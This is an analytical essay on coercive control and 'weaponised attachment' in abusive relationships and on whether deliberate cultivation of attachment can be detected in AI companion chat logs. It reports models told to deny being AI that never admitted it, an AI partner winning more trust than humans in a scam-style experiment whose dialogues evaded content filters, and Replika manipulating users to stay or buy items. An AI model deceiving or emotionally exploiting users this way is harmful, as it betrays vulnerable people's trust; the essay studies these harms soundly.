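# Coercive control as a framework for AI manipulation: can deliberately cultivated attachment be detected in conversation logs?

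## What are coercive control and weaponised attachment?

Some researchers on domestic abuse argue that abusers often deliberately build a victim's love for them and then use it to control the victim. People now form close bonds with conversational AI systems too, and those conversations leave a written record. Could someone reading that record find that the model, its developer or the company running it deliberately cultivated a user's attachment and then exploited it in the same way?

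The argument about abuse combines two older accounts, one of how a person takes away a partner's freedom and one of why the partner may still love that person.

### Coercive control

Coercive control is a sustained pattern of behaviour by which one person dominates another and takes away their freedom, with or without violence. The victim loses control of her daily life, including how she spends her time and money, whom she sees, and even what she eats. The American sociologist Evan Stark, who helped to found an early shelter for battered women, set out the concept in a 2007 book that became one basis for a new criminal offence in Britain. Fitz-Gibbon, Walklate and Meyer (2020), in *Criminalisation of Coercive Control*, report that Stark called it a "liberty crime", but they trace the idea back to writing on violence against wives in the 1970s.

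Stark objected to treating abuse as a series of separate assaults. Stark and Hester (2019), in *Coercive Control*, describe the effects of this approach in Northumberland, where more than 96% of police calls about domestic abuse ended without any conviction or punishment. Officers treated each complaint as new, so a man was no more likely to face a sanction after his fiftieth offence than after his first. Abusive men in counselling also described their violence as separate events, which let them call each one "not that bad". The most striking features of the abuse women reported in health surveys were its frequency, duration and variety.

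British police were already using a standard questionnaire at domestic abuse calls to score the woman's immediate danger. Pooling the old questionnaires showed long-standing violence, threats, isolation and control behind a large share of complaints, at every level of risk. This is directly relevant to reading conversation logs, because the information had been in police files for years but nobody had read the questionnaires as a series.

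The British Home Office adopted coercive control as its framework after a public consultation in 2012. Its working definition describes controlling behaviour as making someone subordinate or dependent by cutting them off from support, exploiting their resources, removing the means of independence and escape, and regulating their daily life. The definition is looser than Stark's idea because it covers "any incident or pattern of incidents", so a single incident can qualify. In 2015 Parliament made coercive or controlling behaviour an offence in England and Wales, carrying up to five years in prison. Scotland passed a broader law in 2018 that also covers former partners.

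Critics of these laws feared that police who had only just begun to take assaults seriously would take them less seriously again if the emphasis moved to intangibles such as "subordination". Stark and Hester answer that coercive control is not a type of violence, and that the level of control in a relationship predicts harms once attributed to physical abuse, including sexual assault and violence after separation.

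The Home Office definition mentions dependence but not love. Money, isolation and fear can keep a person in a relationship she would like to leave. But some victims do not want to leave, or leave and want to go back.

### Traumatic bonding

The psychologists Donald Dutton and Susan Painter named this traumatic bonding in 1981, when writing about battered women and maltreated children who formed powerful ties to the people hurting them. According to Gilbert Reyes's encyclopedia entry *Traumatic Bonding*, it requires that one person dominate the other and that the abuse repeatedly spike and then subside.

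In the learning-theory explanation, the abuser punishes the victim severely until she complies, and her relief when the punishment stops rewards her compliance. Soon afterwards he becomes affectionate, regardless of what she has done. Meanwhile he keeps her away from other people, who might have given her a different picture of herself, and she becomes more dependent on him. Any threat to his dominance starts the cycle again.

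Kindness that comes and goes can bind someone more tightly than constant kindness. Psychologists have studied the general phenomenon, called the partial reinforcement extinction effect, since the 1940s. Experimenters first reward a subject for some response, either every time or only sometimes, and then stop rewarding it. Subjects who were rewarded only sometimes keep responding for longer. *Affective–associative two-process theory* sets out one explanation, which is that these subjects need more evidence before they can tell that anything has changed.

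If kindness had always followed a woman's attempts to make peace, she would know from the first cold response that something had changed. If kindness had followed only one attempt in five, ten failures in a row would still happen about 11% of the time (0.8^10) even if nothing had changed, so she would have little reason to give up after ten failures and might not give up after twenty.

*Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* lists two other explanations. The subject may have learned to carry on while expecting disappointment, or may have learned that a run of disappointments tends to end in a reward. The effect is especially strong when the reward arrives after an unpredictable number of responses.

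In *Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships*, Dutton and Painter (1993) tested the theory on 75 women who had recently left abusive partners, 50 of whom had suffered physical violence. They assessed the women with interviews and questionnaires, then again six months later. By then, attachment to the former partner had fallen by only about 27%. Total abuse, its intermittency and the difference in power between the partners together accounted for 55% of the variation in how attached the women still felt. Intermittency and shifts in the balance of power were among the strongest predictors.

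This is real but limited support. Every woman in the sample had left an abusive relationship, so Dutton and Painter could compare more and less intermittent abuse, but they had no comparison group of women who had not been abused. They also measured the bond only after the relationship had ended, and researchers cannot randomly assign people to abusive partners. Reyes judged that the most puzzling part, the longing that continues after a separation, still lacked rigorous study.

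### Lesiak and Gelsthorpe's interviews

Traumatic bonding theory explains how a bond can form but leaves open whether the abuser intended it. In *The Invisible Abuser*, University of Cambridge criminologists Lesiak and Gelsthorpe (2025) argue that abusers often do. They call this "attachment weaponisation", though "weaponised attachment" is now the more common phrase. It refers to the thesis that an abuser deliberately builds a victim's emotional bond and uses it to control them. The thesis has two parts: cultivation, which is conduct that builds or deepens the attachment, and exploitation, which is using the attachment to get something against the person's interests, such as money, secrecy or obedience.

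Much of the earlier thinking about attachment to abusers was based on hostages, trafficking victims and members of cults. These people could not easily leave, so it is hard to tell how much their attachment kept them there. Lesiak and Gelsthorpe therefore advertised on social media and through a domestic violence charity in Nottingham for women in the United Kingdom who were financially independent, had suffered repeated abuse, and had stayed only because of their feelings. Before each interview, they asked whether money, family or cultural pressure, threats, mental illness or addiction had also played a part. They would have excluded any woman who said yes, but nobody did, presumably because the advertisement had stated the criteria.

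Of 34 women who came forward, 18 took part. They were between 26 and 60 years old and included a general practitioner, a dentist, a science teacher and a programmer. Many had lived apart from their partners, and all the relationships had ended without threats to the women's safety. In most cases the man had left and the woman wanted him back. One researcher interviewed each woman over Zoom for two to three hours, asking ten open questions, starting with "How would you describe your partner?" The researchers then coded the transcripts line by line and grouped the codes into three themes.

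The first theme is the "two-faced soulmate". Every woman described a man who was charming, loving and fun, and also cruel. Sophia (all the names are pseudonyms) had a year or more of what seemed an ideal relationship before she began to feel that she was walking on eggshells. Luna spent hours trying to work out what she had done to make her partner "switch". Amelia had earlier been married for twelve years without abuse. She could not recall a moment from that marriage that stood out as really happy, but she could name a hundred happy moments from the abusive relationship.

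The second theme is childhood trauma. All 18 women reported some adversity in childhood, though they were asked only a general question about what it had been like, and all 18 said that their partners had suffered too. The University of Cambridge's *Study shows how domestic abusers build ‘trauma bonds’ with victims before violence*, a news release of October 2025, describes how the men drew out the women's painful stories by telling their own, then later used what they had learned. Inga's partner talked about her childhood in front of friends, and she came to think he had done it to distance her from them. Amelia's mother had been murdered, and her partner would insist in front of her children that his childhood had been harder. Of the three themes, this one comes closest to showing cultivation and exploitation as separate steps, because the same disclosure first creates closeness and is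 later used against the person who made it.

In the third theme, the women described their attachment as an addiction. Three had moved to other cities to keep from going back. Emma let her parents believe she was moving for a wonderful job, when she had been looking for any job far from him. Moon said that in the months after the break-up "being without him was worse than the abuse", and that the craving then passed.

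Lesiak compares the mechanism to a slot machine, with unpredictable wins and sudden losses. The comparison is reasonable, but the gambling research behind it is limited. *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* cites work in which frequent gamblers took longer than occasional ones to unlearn a response that had been rewarded only some of the time, but it also cites a judgement that the evidence on partial reinforcement in gambling is sparse. There is even less evidence for drugs. According to *Unpredictable Drug Access and its Relevance for Substance Use Disorders*, no one had tested whether unpredictable access makes a drug harder to give up. The women's use of the word "addiction" is good evidence of how the bond felt, but it does not establish that the bond and addiction share a mechanism.

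### From the victim's defect to the abuser's strategy

Lesiak and Gelsthorpe contrast their thesis with three older explanations. The first held that women enjoyed the abuse (masochism). The second held that they had learned to be helpless, an idea drawn from experiments in which dogs received electric shocks. The third, codependency, came out of Alcoholics Anonymous and holds that the victim "enables" her partner's behaviour because it satisfies some need of her own. All three attribute the problem to something wrong with the victim. Lesiak and Gelsthorpe compare this to investigating road accidents on the assumption that the pedestrian is always at fault.

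In *Kept in Check*, an interview study, social and health professionals who deal with partner violence described strong co-dependence between the partners and even "complicity". One psychotherapist in the judicial service thought that people in these relationships often choose a troubled partner in the hope of saving him.

Lesiak and Gelsthorpe shift the explanation for the victim's attachment from the victim's supposed codependency to the perpetrator's strategy. They treat the bond as an instrument of the abuse, whereas earlier writers had mostly treated it as an after-effect. In the University of Cambridge release, Lesiak calls the attachment "the result of deliberate brainwashing by a perpetrator".

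The first change is smaller than it sounds, because Dutton and Painter had already taken the cause out of the victim's character. In 1993 they included each woman's own history among their measures, but the dynamics of the relationship predicted her later attachment better. Lesiak and Gelsthorpe also credit earlier work on "trauma-coerced attachment", a related term for a bond formed under fear and control, which Agius and Vella Fondacaro (2026), in *Intimate Partner Violence*, are now exploring through interviews in Malta. Lesiak and Gelsthorpe still think that childhood trauma made the women more vulnerable to these tactics, but they deny that this vulnerability explains the abuse.

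The second change is more relevant here but has less evidence behind it, because a victim can report what her partner did more easily than what he intended. The interviews do show that a strong bond can persist without captivity or financial dependence, since a few clear cases are enough to establish that. The authors also claim that intermittent reinforcement *alone* can produce such a bond. Their sample cannot support this, because all 18 women also reported childhood adversity, there was no comparison group, and a woman with her own salary can still be the weaker party in a relationship. A charity called The Pixel Project is nonetheless helping to turn the research into a toolkit for professionals who work with victims, according to Psychology Today's *Why Do I Miss Someone Who Hurt Me?* (2026).

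### Can a person be attached to an AI?

A companion AI is a conversational system that people use, or that a company designs, for a continuing social, emotional or romantic relationship. Replika, one of the best known, has more than 42 million users, its company claims, and Character.AI reportedly has 20 million a month, more than half of them under 24, according to Singapore Management University. The log of such a relationship contains the messages from both sides and, where the company keeps them, their times and data about each session. Lesiak and Gelsthorpe had no comparable record and worked from one partner's memory of events, some of them years old.

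Logs can also show behaviour that people do not report. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study of students in which 92.9% talked to AI as they would to a companion, while 11.8% acknowledged using it for companionship.

Companionship falls short of attachment, and a recent review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* disputes that anyone has shown attachment to AI. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports the result. The reviewers used the definition from classic attachment theory, which requires a bond to serve four functions: the person wants to stay close to the attachment figure, turns to it in distress (a safe haven), relies on it as a base from which to explore the world, and suffers when separated from it. Liking a chatbot, using it every day or finding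 it good company is not enough. Across 12 studies of robots and chatbots, the reviewers found personally meaningful connections but no adequate demonstration of attachment in the full sense, or of a distinct behavioural addiction.

The review has weaknesses. Records of the original literature search no longer existed, so the team rechecked each source, and they do not claim the 12 studies are exhaustive. Two were preprints. More importantly, failing to demonstrate attachment does not show that there is none, especially when few studies looked for all four functions.

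Other researchers use "attachment" more loosely. An editorial, *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, describes a 15-item AI Attachment Scale developed with 1,259 participants. The scale covers emotional closeness, the use of AI in place of human contact, and moral regard for the system. Only emotional closeness looks much like attachment in the classic sense. A Harvard article takes the opposite view to the reviewers and calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects". It cites a study in which Replika users rated their companion as closer to them than anyone except a family member. There is also some evidence on separation. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users grieve when an update changes their companion's personality. Such grief fits one of the four functions, but it is little evidence of whether the companion ever served as a base for exploring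 the world.

Much of this disagreement is about definitions. *Human-AI attachment* describes a split between scholars who want to keep strictly to the interpersonal definition and others who have moved away from it. Below, *attachment* to an AI has the weaker meaning of a felt bond strong enough that the person seeks the system out and would find losing it painful. The term does not name a disorder, and *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots. *Emotional overreliance* means reliance on an AI for emotional support that has become compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces the person's autonomy.

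The weaker meaning of attachment is enough for the question about logs, because an attachment can be exploited if the attached person cares enough about keeping it to give something up. Lesiak and Gelsthorpe did not check their participants against the four functions either; they treated the women's declared feelings as the bond.

The mechanism of traumatic bonding is harder to apply to AI companions because it requires cruelty that alternates with kindness, and the Harvard article describes companions as offering instant access, steady affirmation and little risk of rejection. If that is accurate, people may be growing attached to them for reasons that have little to do with intermittent reward, and searching the logs for cycles of abuse and relief could miss attachment cultivated through constant warmth.

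## How is an abuser's intention established?

Lesiak and Gelsthorpe inferred the intentions of the men they describe from what 18 women remembered, without speaking to any of the men. Their use of the word "weaponised" depends on that inference. If this kind of inference is unreliable for human abusers, it will be no more reliable for AI systems, whose capacity to intend anything is disputed.

The researchers also describe the abuser's intention with more certainty in the discussion and publicity than in the findings, although the evidence is the same. In the findings, the abuser presents himself as caring "probably to deceive the victim". In the discussion, perpetrators "deliberately exploit" the human tendency to form bonds, and the University of Cambridge release calls the bond "intentionally manufactured".

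### From pattern to purpose

Lesiak and Gelsthorpe do not set out their argument step by step, but it seems to be this:

1. The women's accounts of their partners are strikingly alike.
2. The men's behaviour came in an order that served control: charm and shared confidences, then cruelty, then affection again.
3. Therefore the men engineered the women's attachment.

The conclusion needs one more assumption, which is that the accounts would probably look different if the men had planned nothing.

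Lesiak told the university that the patterns were so consistent that "it was as if all these women were talking about the same man". After 12 interviews the analysis had stopped producing new themes. But the entry criteria explain much of this consistency. Women had to have been abused repeatedly and to have stayed only for love, which a man who was always cruel would seldom have inspired. Almost any woman who qualified would therefore describe a man who was sometimes cruel and sometimes kind, whether he was following a strategy or could not control his moods.

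The women may also have learned to tell their stories in similar terms. Some used the vocabulary of therapy and self-help, such as "red flags" (Sophia) and "cognitive dissonance" (Anna). One researcher conducted all the interviews and, after Jane described her partner as caring but reckless, reasonably asked about his two sides. The 18 accounts are therefore not quite independent observations.

The accounts differ on intention. Anna thought the pain she and her partner shared was "just an illusion so he could keep me around". Jane, by contrast, called her partner impulsive and "unaware or uncaring" about his effect on other people, and said that he "thought about what he wanted and just went after that". In *Reproductive coercion and abuse in intimate relationships*, Tarzia and McKenzie (2024) interviewed 30 Australian victims about why their partners had interfered with their reproductive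 choices. They named their first theme "His needs came first", which a man can do without any plan to make a woman love him.

Charm followed by cruelty is weaker evidence of a plan than it seems. Lesiak and Gelsthorpe compare this order of events to a seven-stage model of how adults are groomed, in which the groomer selects a victim, gains her trust and meets her needs before the abuse begins. The order fits that model, but it also fits most relationships that go wrong, because few people would keep seeing someone who was cruel from the start. Cruelty that started only once the woman had moved in, or the same sequence with each of the man's previous partners, would be better evidence, because ordinary decline does not predict either. The interviews covered one relationship from one side, so they could hardly provide such evidence.

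Anna reported, more tellingly, that her partner would give her everything she wanted when she pulled away. His kindness depended on what she did, and he gained from it. I would expect a calculating man to behave like this, but a man terrified of being left might do the same.

Most of the men had left women who wanted them back, which is also awkward for the thesis. If they had built the attachment to control someone, it is odd that they gave up the control while the attachment was still strong. They may have already got what they wanted, or they may have left as a further cruelty, but the women had no way of knowing.

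### Habit, insecurity and hindsight

Abusers may learn which tactics work without planning them. *Understanding Intimate Partner Violence*, an article on coercive control as entrapment, describes the tactics as "developed by trial and error over time" by the person who knows the victim most intimately.

 

Suppose a man shouts, his partner packs a bag, he cries and talks about his childhood, and she stays. Next time he cries sooner. After a few years he has a routine that works well on her because her reactions have shaped it, though he may never have thought of it as a routine. On the account in *Understanding Intimate Partner Violence*, trial and error would produce tactics that closely fit the victim, so a close fit cannot show that he designed them in advance. Some of his behavior may also be habit from before the relationship. Anna, for example, had seen her partner and his mother hit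 each other in front of his younger siblings.

The men may also have been insecure. Maya's partner said he had grown up in an orphanage where he was "abused in every possible way", and Kim's said that at ten he had held his sister while she choked to death. Lesiak and Gelsthorpe treat telling such stories as a tactic, but if the stories were true, the men may at first have been confiding in someone. Wong (2025), a psychologist writing about risk factors for partner violence, links insecure attachment to a desire for dominance, but cautions that long-term studies still need to confirm how strong the links are.

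Hindsight can also shape a woman's account of her partner's intention. Inga's remark that her partner had meant to distance her from her friends began with the words "with hindsight". Once a woman has concluded that a relationship was abusive, she has good reason to reinterpret its early kindness as bait. She may be right, but she can no longer easily recover what she would have said about it at the time. Messages or a diary from Sophia's happy first year would show what her partner did and how she took it, without the later interpretation.

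None of this rules out intention. An insecure man can stumble on a tactic by accident and later come to know what it does. According to *Development and Validation of the Psychological Abuse in Relationships Scale*, research with men who have used psychological abuse suggests that they aim to control their victims by lowering their self-worth and creating dependence, fear and anguish. This is better evidence of purpose than a victim's guess, but it supports an intention to control more than an intention to inspire love, since a person can be dependent on someone she dislikes.

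### Intention in the research definitions

Many researchers build intention into the definition of coercive control. Hamberger, Larsen and Lehrner reviewed the field in 2017, and Research in Practice's *Coercive control impacts on children and young people in the family environment* (2018) cites them for the observation that various studies describe control as goal-oriented or intentional behaviour. *The Experience of the Coercive Control Scale* lists three facets from this earlier research:

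- the abuser's intentionality or goal orientation, as opposed to his motivation
- the victim's negative perception of the controlling behaviour
- the abuser's ability to gain control through credible threats

Distinguishing intention from motivation removes some of the apparent conflict with the rival explanations. A man's intention is what he is trying to bring about, such as his partner staying at home, and his motivation is why he wants it, such as jealousy, fear of being left or a belief that he is entitled to obedience. Insecure attachment is mainly an explanation of motivation. If Wong is right that it can produce a desire for dominance, it may even make an intention to control more likely. Habit and hindsight are more serious rivals, because a man may act out of habit with no current aim, and someone looking back may see an aim that was never there.

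Weaponised attachment fits the other two facets badly. A woman who adores her partner may not perceive his attention negatively until much later, and the women in Lesiak and Gelsthorpe's study reported no threats that kept them in the relationship. Identifying coercive control in such a case depends almost entirely on intention, which is the facet outsiders find hardest to observe.

Questionnaires do not establish intention either. Wilson and Timmons Fritz (2021), in *Psychometric Properties of the Coercion in Intimate Partner Relationships Scale*, define coercive control as the systematic use of demands, threats and surveillance to gain control over someone. They note that existing measures do not cover all three behaviours, and they tested one that does on 541 participants. Its subscales measure demands, threats, surveillance and the response to demands, but none measures whether the abuser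 aims to gain control, which is part of the definition.

A combination of behaviours can be some evidence of an abuser's purpose. If a man tells his partner to be home by six, threatens her with consequences if she is late and then tracks her phone, it is hard to explain all three without supposing that he wants her home by six. Affection is much weaker evidence of purpose, because it usually comes without a demand, a threat or a check on compliance.

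Effects are easier to ask about than intentions. *The Measurement of Domestic Abuse*, on the redevelopment of the Crime Survey for England and Wales, describes the particular psychological damage of coercive control in terms of its impact on victims, including their sense of self. A victim can describe that impact without knowing what her partner intended. But severe effects do not prove intent, since people also do great harm through carelessness.

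### Three laws, three mental elements

A man can be responsible for what he does to his partner without having planned it. If he knows that she has stopped sleeping and seeing her friends because of him, and he carries on because it suits him, he has wronged her. Lesiak and Gelsthorpe's larger aim is to stop victims from being blamed. For that, they need to show that the man's conduct caused the attachment, but they could drop the claim of "deliberate brainwashing" without putting any blame back on the woman.

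Legislators have disagreed about how much planning to require. In England and Wales, section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015* requires that the defendant "knows or ought to know" that his behaviour will have a serious effect on the victim. He ought to know whatever "a reasonable person in possession of the same information would know". The prosecution must prove a serious effect, but not that he wanted to control her. The effect is serious if she feared violence on at least two occasions, or if she suffered serious alarm or distress with a substantial adverse effect on her daily life. He has a defence if he believed he was acting in her best interests and his behaviour was reasonable, unless he made her fear violence.

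Under the Domestic Abuse (Scotland) Act 2018, the defendant must either intend to cause physical or psychological harm or be "reckless as to whether the course of behaviour causes B to suffer" it. A reasonable person must also consider the harm likely, though it need not happen. The Act comes closest of the three to naming cultivated attachment, because its list of abusive effects begins with "making B dependent on, or subordinate to, A". Behaviour can count as abusive if it has that purpose, or if a reasonable person would think it likely to have that effect.

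New South Wales has the strictest test. Its *Crimes Legislation Amendment (Coercive Control) Act 2022* applies only if the offender "intends the course of conduct to coerce or control the other person". An earlier public draft also covered recklessness. According to Wangmann's *Criminalising Coercive Control in New South Wales*, the government removed it mainly for fear that police would mistake victims for offenders, and because of the high incarceration rate of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. Wangmann thinks an offence of this kind should include recklessness because the abuse is hidden, often tailored to one victim, and readily minimised or excused by the abuser. She also cites Cassandra Wiener's interviews with judicial officers in England and Wales, who thought convictions would have been extremely difficult to secure if prosecutors had to prove intent. The Act requires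 a review to consider adding recklessness, and Korosi's *Submission to the Statutory Review of the NSW Coercive Control Law* (2026) is one of the responses to that review.

In a hypothetical case, a man shouts at his partner most weeks, begs forgiveness each time, and sulks whenever she goes out, until she stops going. He sincerely thinks of himself as a devoted partner with a temper. An English court could convict him if the effect on her was serious and a reasonable person who knew what he knew would have foreseen it. A Scottish court could convict him if he was reckless about harming her. In New South Wales, the jury would have to be sure that he meant to coerce or control her. He might be acquitted there if he sulked only because he was miserable, but sulking to keep her at home would count as intending to control her, whatever he called it.

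None of the three laws requires proof that a man deliberately cultivated his partner's attachment. Even a conviction in New South Wales would establish only that he intended to control her, not whether her attachment was a means of control or a by-product. Courts can therefore convict abusers without testing the thesis of weaponised attachment.

### How a jury infers intention

The Judicial Commission of NSW's *Abusive behaviour towards intimate partners* suggests what judges in the state should tell juries. Jurors may infer what a defendant intended from his words and conduct. Even if he never stated an aim, his actions and their circumstances may be the most convincing evidence. The prosecution must prove that he intended the whole course of conduct to coerce or control, but not that he intended each act, taken alone, to do so. Giving flowers can therefore be part of a controlling course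 of conduct even if nobody could show what he meant by it.

The suggested direction also covers results that are the "obvious and inevitable consequence" of an act. If someone knowingly does such an act, a jury may readily conclude that he intended the result. This reasoning works badly for attachment, which is not an inevitable result of mistreatment. Lesiak and Gelsthorpe cite an FBI estimate from the late 1990s that victims showed any feature of Stockholm syndrome, a hostage's bond with a captor, in about 8% of more than 1,200 hostage and barricade cases. The rate among romantic partners could be much higher, but a jury cannot presume that a man who alternates kindness with cruelty knows love will follow, unless he has seen it happen before.

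### Phone messages as evidence

In these cases, messages between partners can be part of the abuse, since the Scottish Act counts "saying or otherwise communicating something" as behaviour and the New South Wales Act covers monitoring a person by technology. They can also be evidence of what the sender knew and wanted. Lenz Legal's *Coercive Control Charges in NSW*, a defence firm's page for prospective clients, states that the offence "is proved largely through digital records". The page gives no figures, so this is a lawyer's impression, but it is plausible for an offence that consists of a long pattern of behaviour.

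A message thread has an advantage over the interviews because nobody wrote it with hindsight. It records the order of events and what each person had told the other by a given date. If a woman wrote to her partner in March that his threats to harm himself frightened her, he cannot credibly claim in June that he didn't know.

Phone messages also leave a lot out. "Where are you?" could be a friendly question or an order, depending on what happened the last time she failed to answer, which probably took place in person and so isn't in the messages. Investigators need the whole thread from both sides, with times, and some assurance about who was using the phone. They also need outside evidence, such as bank records or accounts from friends who can say when she stopped seeing them. A few selected screenshots can even make the victim look like the abuser. Wangmann describes how police who look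 at one incident without its context may identify the victim as the offender, and a single furious reply from a woman who has endured months of abuse could mislead them in the same way.

A conviction can depend on a conversation that is missing from the message thread, as it did in a well-known Massachusetts case. In 2014 Conrad Roy, who was 18, killed himself after his girlfriend, 17-year-old Michelle Carter, had repeatedly urged him to do so by text message. Prosecutors charged her with involuntary manslaughter, which in that state can rest on reckless conduct, so this was not a coercive control case. They argued that she wanted sympathy as a grieving girlfriend. The judge who convicted her in 2017 based the verdict on a phone call during the attempt, in which she told Roy to continue after he had stopped, rather than on the messages urging him on. Nobody had recorded the call, so the evidence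 of what she said came from a message she sent to a friend about two months later. Phone records confirmed that she and Roy had been speaking at the time. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019).

The same reasoning applies to affectionate messages. "I can't live without you" is an ordinary thing for a person in love to write. It looks different if a man sends it within the hour every time his partner mentions leaving, she has already told him that it frightens her into staying, and each time she then gives up a plan he disliked. The evidence of his intention is that sequence, what he knew and what he gained, none of which is in the sentence itself.

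## Who is the perpetrator when an AI holds the conversation?

When a man texts "I can't live without you" to his partner, a court may struggle to decide what he meant, but it usually knows who sent the message. A companion AI can send the same words without any one person having chosen them. One company may have trained the model, another may have written its standing instructions, and a stranger may have created the character. The recipient may not know that an AI wrote the message.

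An investigator who finds cultivation in a log therefore still has to work out whose it was. There are five candidates.

| Candidate | What it could intend | What it gains | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Disputed | No money, though training reinforces replies that score well | The log, and reruns of the conversation with one thing changed |
| The developer, who trains the model | To make people come back or stay longer | Revenue, market share, conversations to train on | Training targets, test results, internal messages |
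| The operator, who deploys the model to users | To sell subscriptions and extras, or stop people leaving | Fees, purchases, personal data | Instructions to the model, sales records, experiments on users |
| The author of a character | To make the character popular, or to hurt someone | Followers, amusement, revenge | The character's settings and their earlier versions |
| A user who turns an AI on someone else | To defraud, harass or control that person | Money, obedience | The user's own prompts, the target's messages, payments |

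One company can be several of these at once. Luka, Inc. both develops and operates Replika. The operator of a smaller app may instead rent a model from a large developer. The developer may then know nothing about the app's instructions, and the operator may know little about what the developer rewarded in training.

A Massachusetts criminal case shows how a person can write their purpose into a chatbot character's settings. In the US Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), James Florence admitted using a woman's name, image and personal details to create at least three chatbots on two platforms. If a stranger asked where she lived, the chatbot could give the woman's real address and invite him over. A court sentenced Florence to nine years in prison for cyberstalking her and other women over 16 years, according to the department.

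Florence wanted to harass his victim, not to win anyone's affection, and she took no part in the conversations. Someone reading one of those logs would see only a flirtatious character giving an address that looked made up. The settings show that the address was real and that Florence had put it there.

### Romance-baiting fraud

The clearest human purpose behind affectionate AI messages is theft. In romance-baiting fraud, criminals befriend or court a stranger by text for weeks, then steer them into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five victims and 145 insiders. The insiders included 115 low-level workers, most of whom traffickers had forced into compounds in Southeast Asia.

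In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on finding targets and winning their trust. Once a target trusted them, they had to pass the conversation to a senior colleague, who took the money. In the compounds, cultivation and exploitation are separate jobs, with scripts and quotas. One survivor described training in "how to better manipulate and control the client". This is more direct evidence of purpose than anything in Lesiak and Gelsthorpe's interviews.

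The compounds also separate the person who writes the messages from the person whose purpose they serve. A trafficked worker who copies out an affectionate message may only want to avoid a beating, while the syndicate wants the target's savings. The syndicate's intention stays the same if a language model replaces the worker.

That replacement has begun. In 34 interviews from late 2024 onwards, every insider reported using ChatGPT daily at work, mainly to polish, translate and draft messages. None described a compound that had handed the whole trust-building stage to AI. They said the main barrier was that trafficked labour was still cheaper.

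Gressel and colleagues ran a seven-day experiment with 22 volunteers, mainly from a university community, to test whether a model could do a scammer's job. The volunteers thought the research was about how people form relationships online. They had to chat with each of two partners for at least 15 minutes a day, and did not know that one was an AI, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other was a person with six hours of training. Both partners followed a plan based on real scam playbooks but kept the relationship platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

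The volunteers trusted the AI more than the human (p = 0.007 on the combined score). The difference was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and weaker for how reliable they thought each partner was (p = 0.076). They sent most of their messages to the AI, and one said its company was "almost addictive". About 46% installed the app the AI recommended, compared with 18% for the app the human recommended.

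The app result is weaker than it looks, because only roughly ten people complied with the AI and four with the human. On a standard exact test for paired answers, a gap of that size would be significant only if all four people who complied with the human had also complied with the AI. The partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle and a productivity tool, under different pretexts, and some volunteers may have preferred the productivity tool. The trust result is stronger, though the human partners lacked a professional fraudster's experience, and a week is short for a fraud that often takes months.

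In this experiment, it was the researchers who deliberately cultivated trust. They wrote the plan, chose the final request and told the model to deny being an AI. They also gave the same instructions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and repeatedly asked each whether it was an AI, and none ever admitted it. The final request was to install an app, which was of no use to the model. The volunteers' side of the chat contained neither the plan nor the instructions.

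The first week of a romance fraud can read like the start of a friendship, so the messages alone reveal very little. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 artificial dialogues covering the early stages of the fraud, before anyone takes money, and ran them through three commercial content filters. The filters correctly identified none of them, although Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of a comparison set of tax scams. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the romance dialogues, but always for the wrong reason, once mistaking a friendly joke about awkwardness for harassment.

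### When the chatbot seems to start it

An ordinary companion app has no syndicate behind it, and the worrying behaviour often seems to come from the chatbot. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 Replika users had posted, mostly as screenshots, on Replika's largest Reddit forum between March 2017 and March 2023. Two researchers coded 2,000 excerpts by hand, and the language model GPT-4o coded the rest.

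They identified harmful behaviour by the chatbot in 29.3% of the excerpts and sorted it into six categories:

- harassment and violence, including unwanted sexual advances (34.3% of the harmful cases)
- relational transgression, which means breaking the spoken or unspoken rules of a relationship (25.9%)
- false or misleading information (18.7%)
- verbal abuse and hate (9.4%)
- encouragement of substance abuse or self-harm (7.4%)
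- privacy violations, such as implying that it was watching the user (4.1%)

Relational transgression is the most relevant category here because it includes control (6.2% of harmful cases) and manipulation (3.5%). Together these account for 1,004 cases, just under 3% of all excerpts. One user asked whether to leave work early, and Replika answered yes, "because you want to spend more time with me". Another had bought Replika a virtual outfit and mentioned not having enough coins left for a necklace. Replika asked for the necklace, and the user promised to try. This is a small example of possible exploitation, and it benefits Luka, which sells the virtual clothes.

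These percentages don't measure how often Replika behaved this way, because people choose which conversations to post and probably favour strange and upsetting ones. GPT-4o may also have applied the labels too freely, since the human coders found harm in only 22.7% of their random sample. The most important limitation for coercive control is that an excerpt is usually just a few exchanges long, so it can contain a controlling remark but not the sustained pattern that Stark thought police were missing.

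Zhang and colleagues also classified the chatbot's role in each kind of harm by who started it and how directly the chatbot took part. If the chatbot started it, they call it a *perpetrator* when it does the harmful thing itself, such as insulting the user, and an *instigator* when it nudges the user towards something harmful, such as drugs. If the user started it, the chatbot is a *facilitator* when it joins in or helps, and an *enabler* when it approves or fails to object.

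It can be hard to tell even who started it. The user brought up the necklace, but the request for it came from Replika.

The roles describe what happened in the conversation, regardless of who intended it. Replika told one user, "I'll do anything to make you stay with me". That line makes it a perpetrator whether Luka trained it to be clingy, instructed it to be clingy or didn't know that it was. Zhang and colleagues seem to accept this, because their discussion of accountability traces every role back to people. They want developers and organisations to answer for the algorithm's behaviour when the AI is a perpetrator, developers to answer for their design choices when it is an instigator, and organisations to answer for missing safeguards when it is a facilitator or enabler. The scheme has no separate role for a user who uses the AI against a third person, a possibility they mention but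 did not observe.

### Chatbot-driven abuse

*Invisible No More*, a British report on violence against women and girls (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), puts the chatbot in a similar position. The report calls abuse "chatbot-driven" when the chatbot starts it without particular prompting from the user. It distinguishes this from abuse that a chatbot helps a user commit, acts out in role play or makes seem normal.

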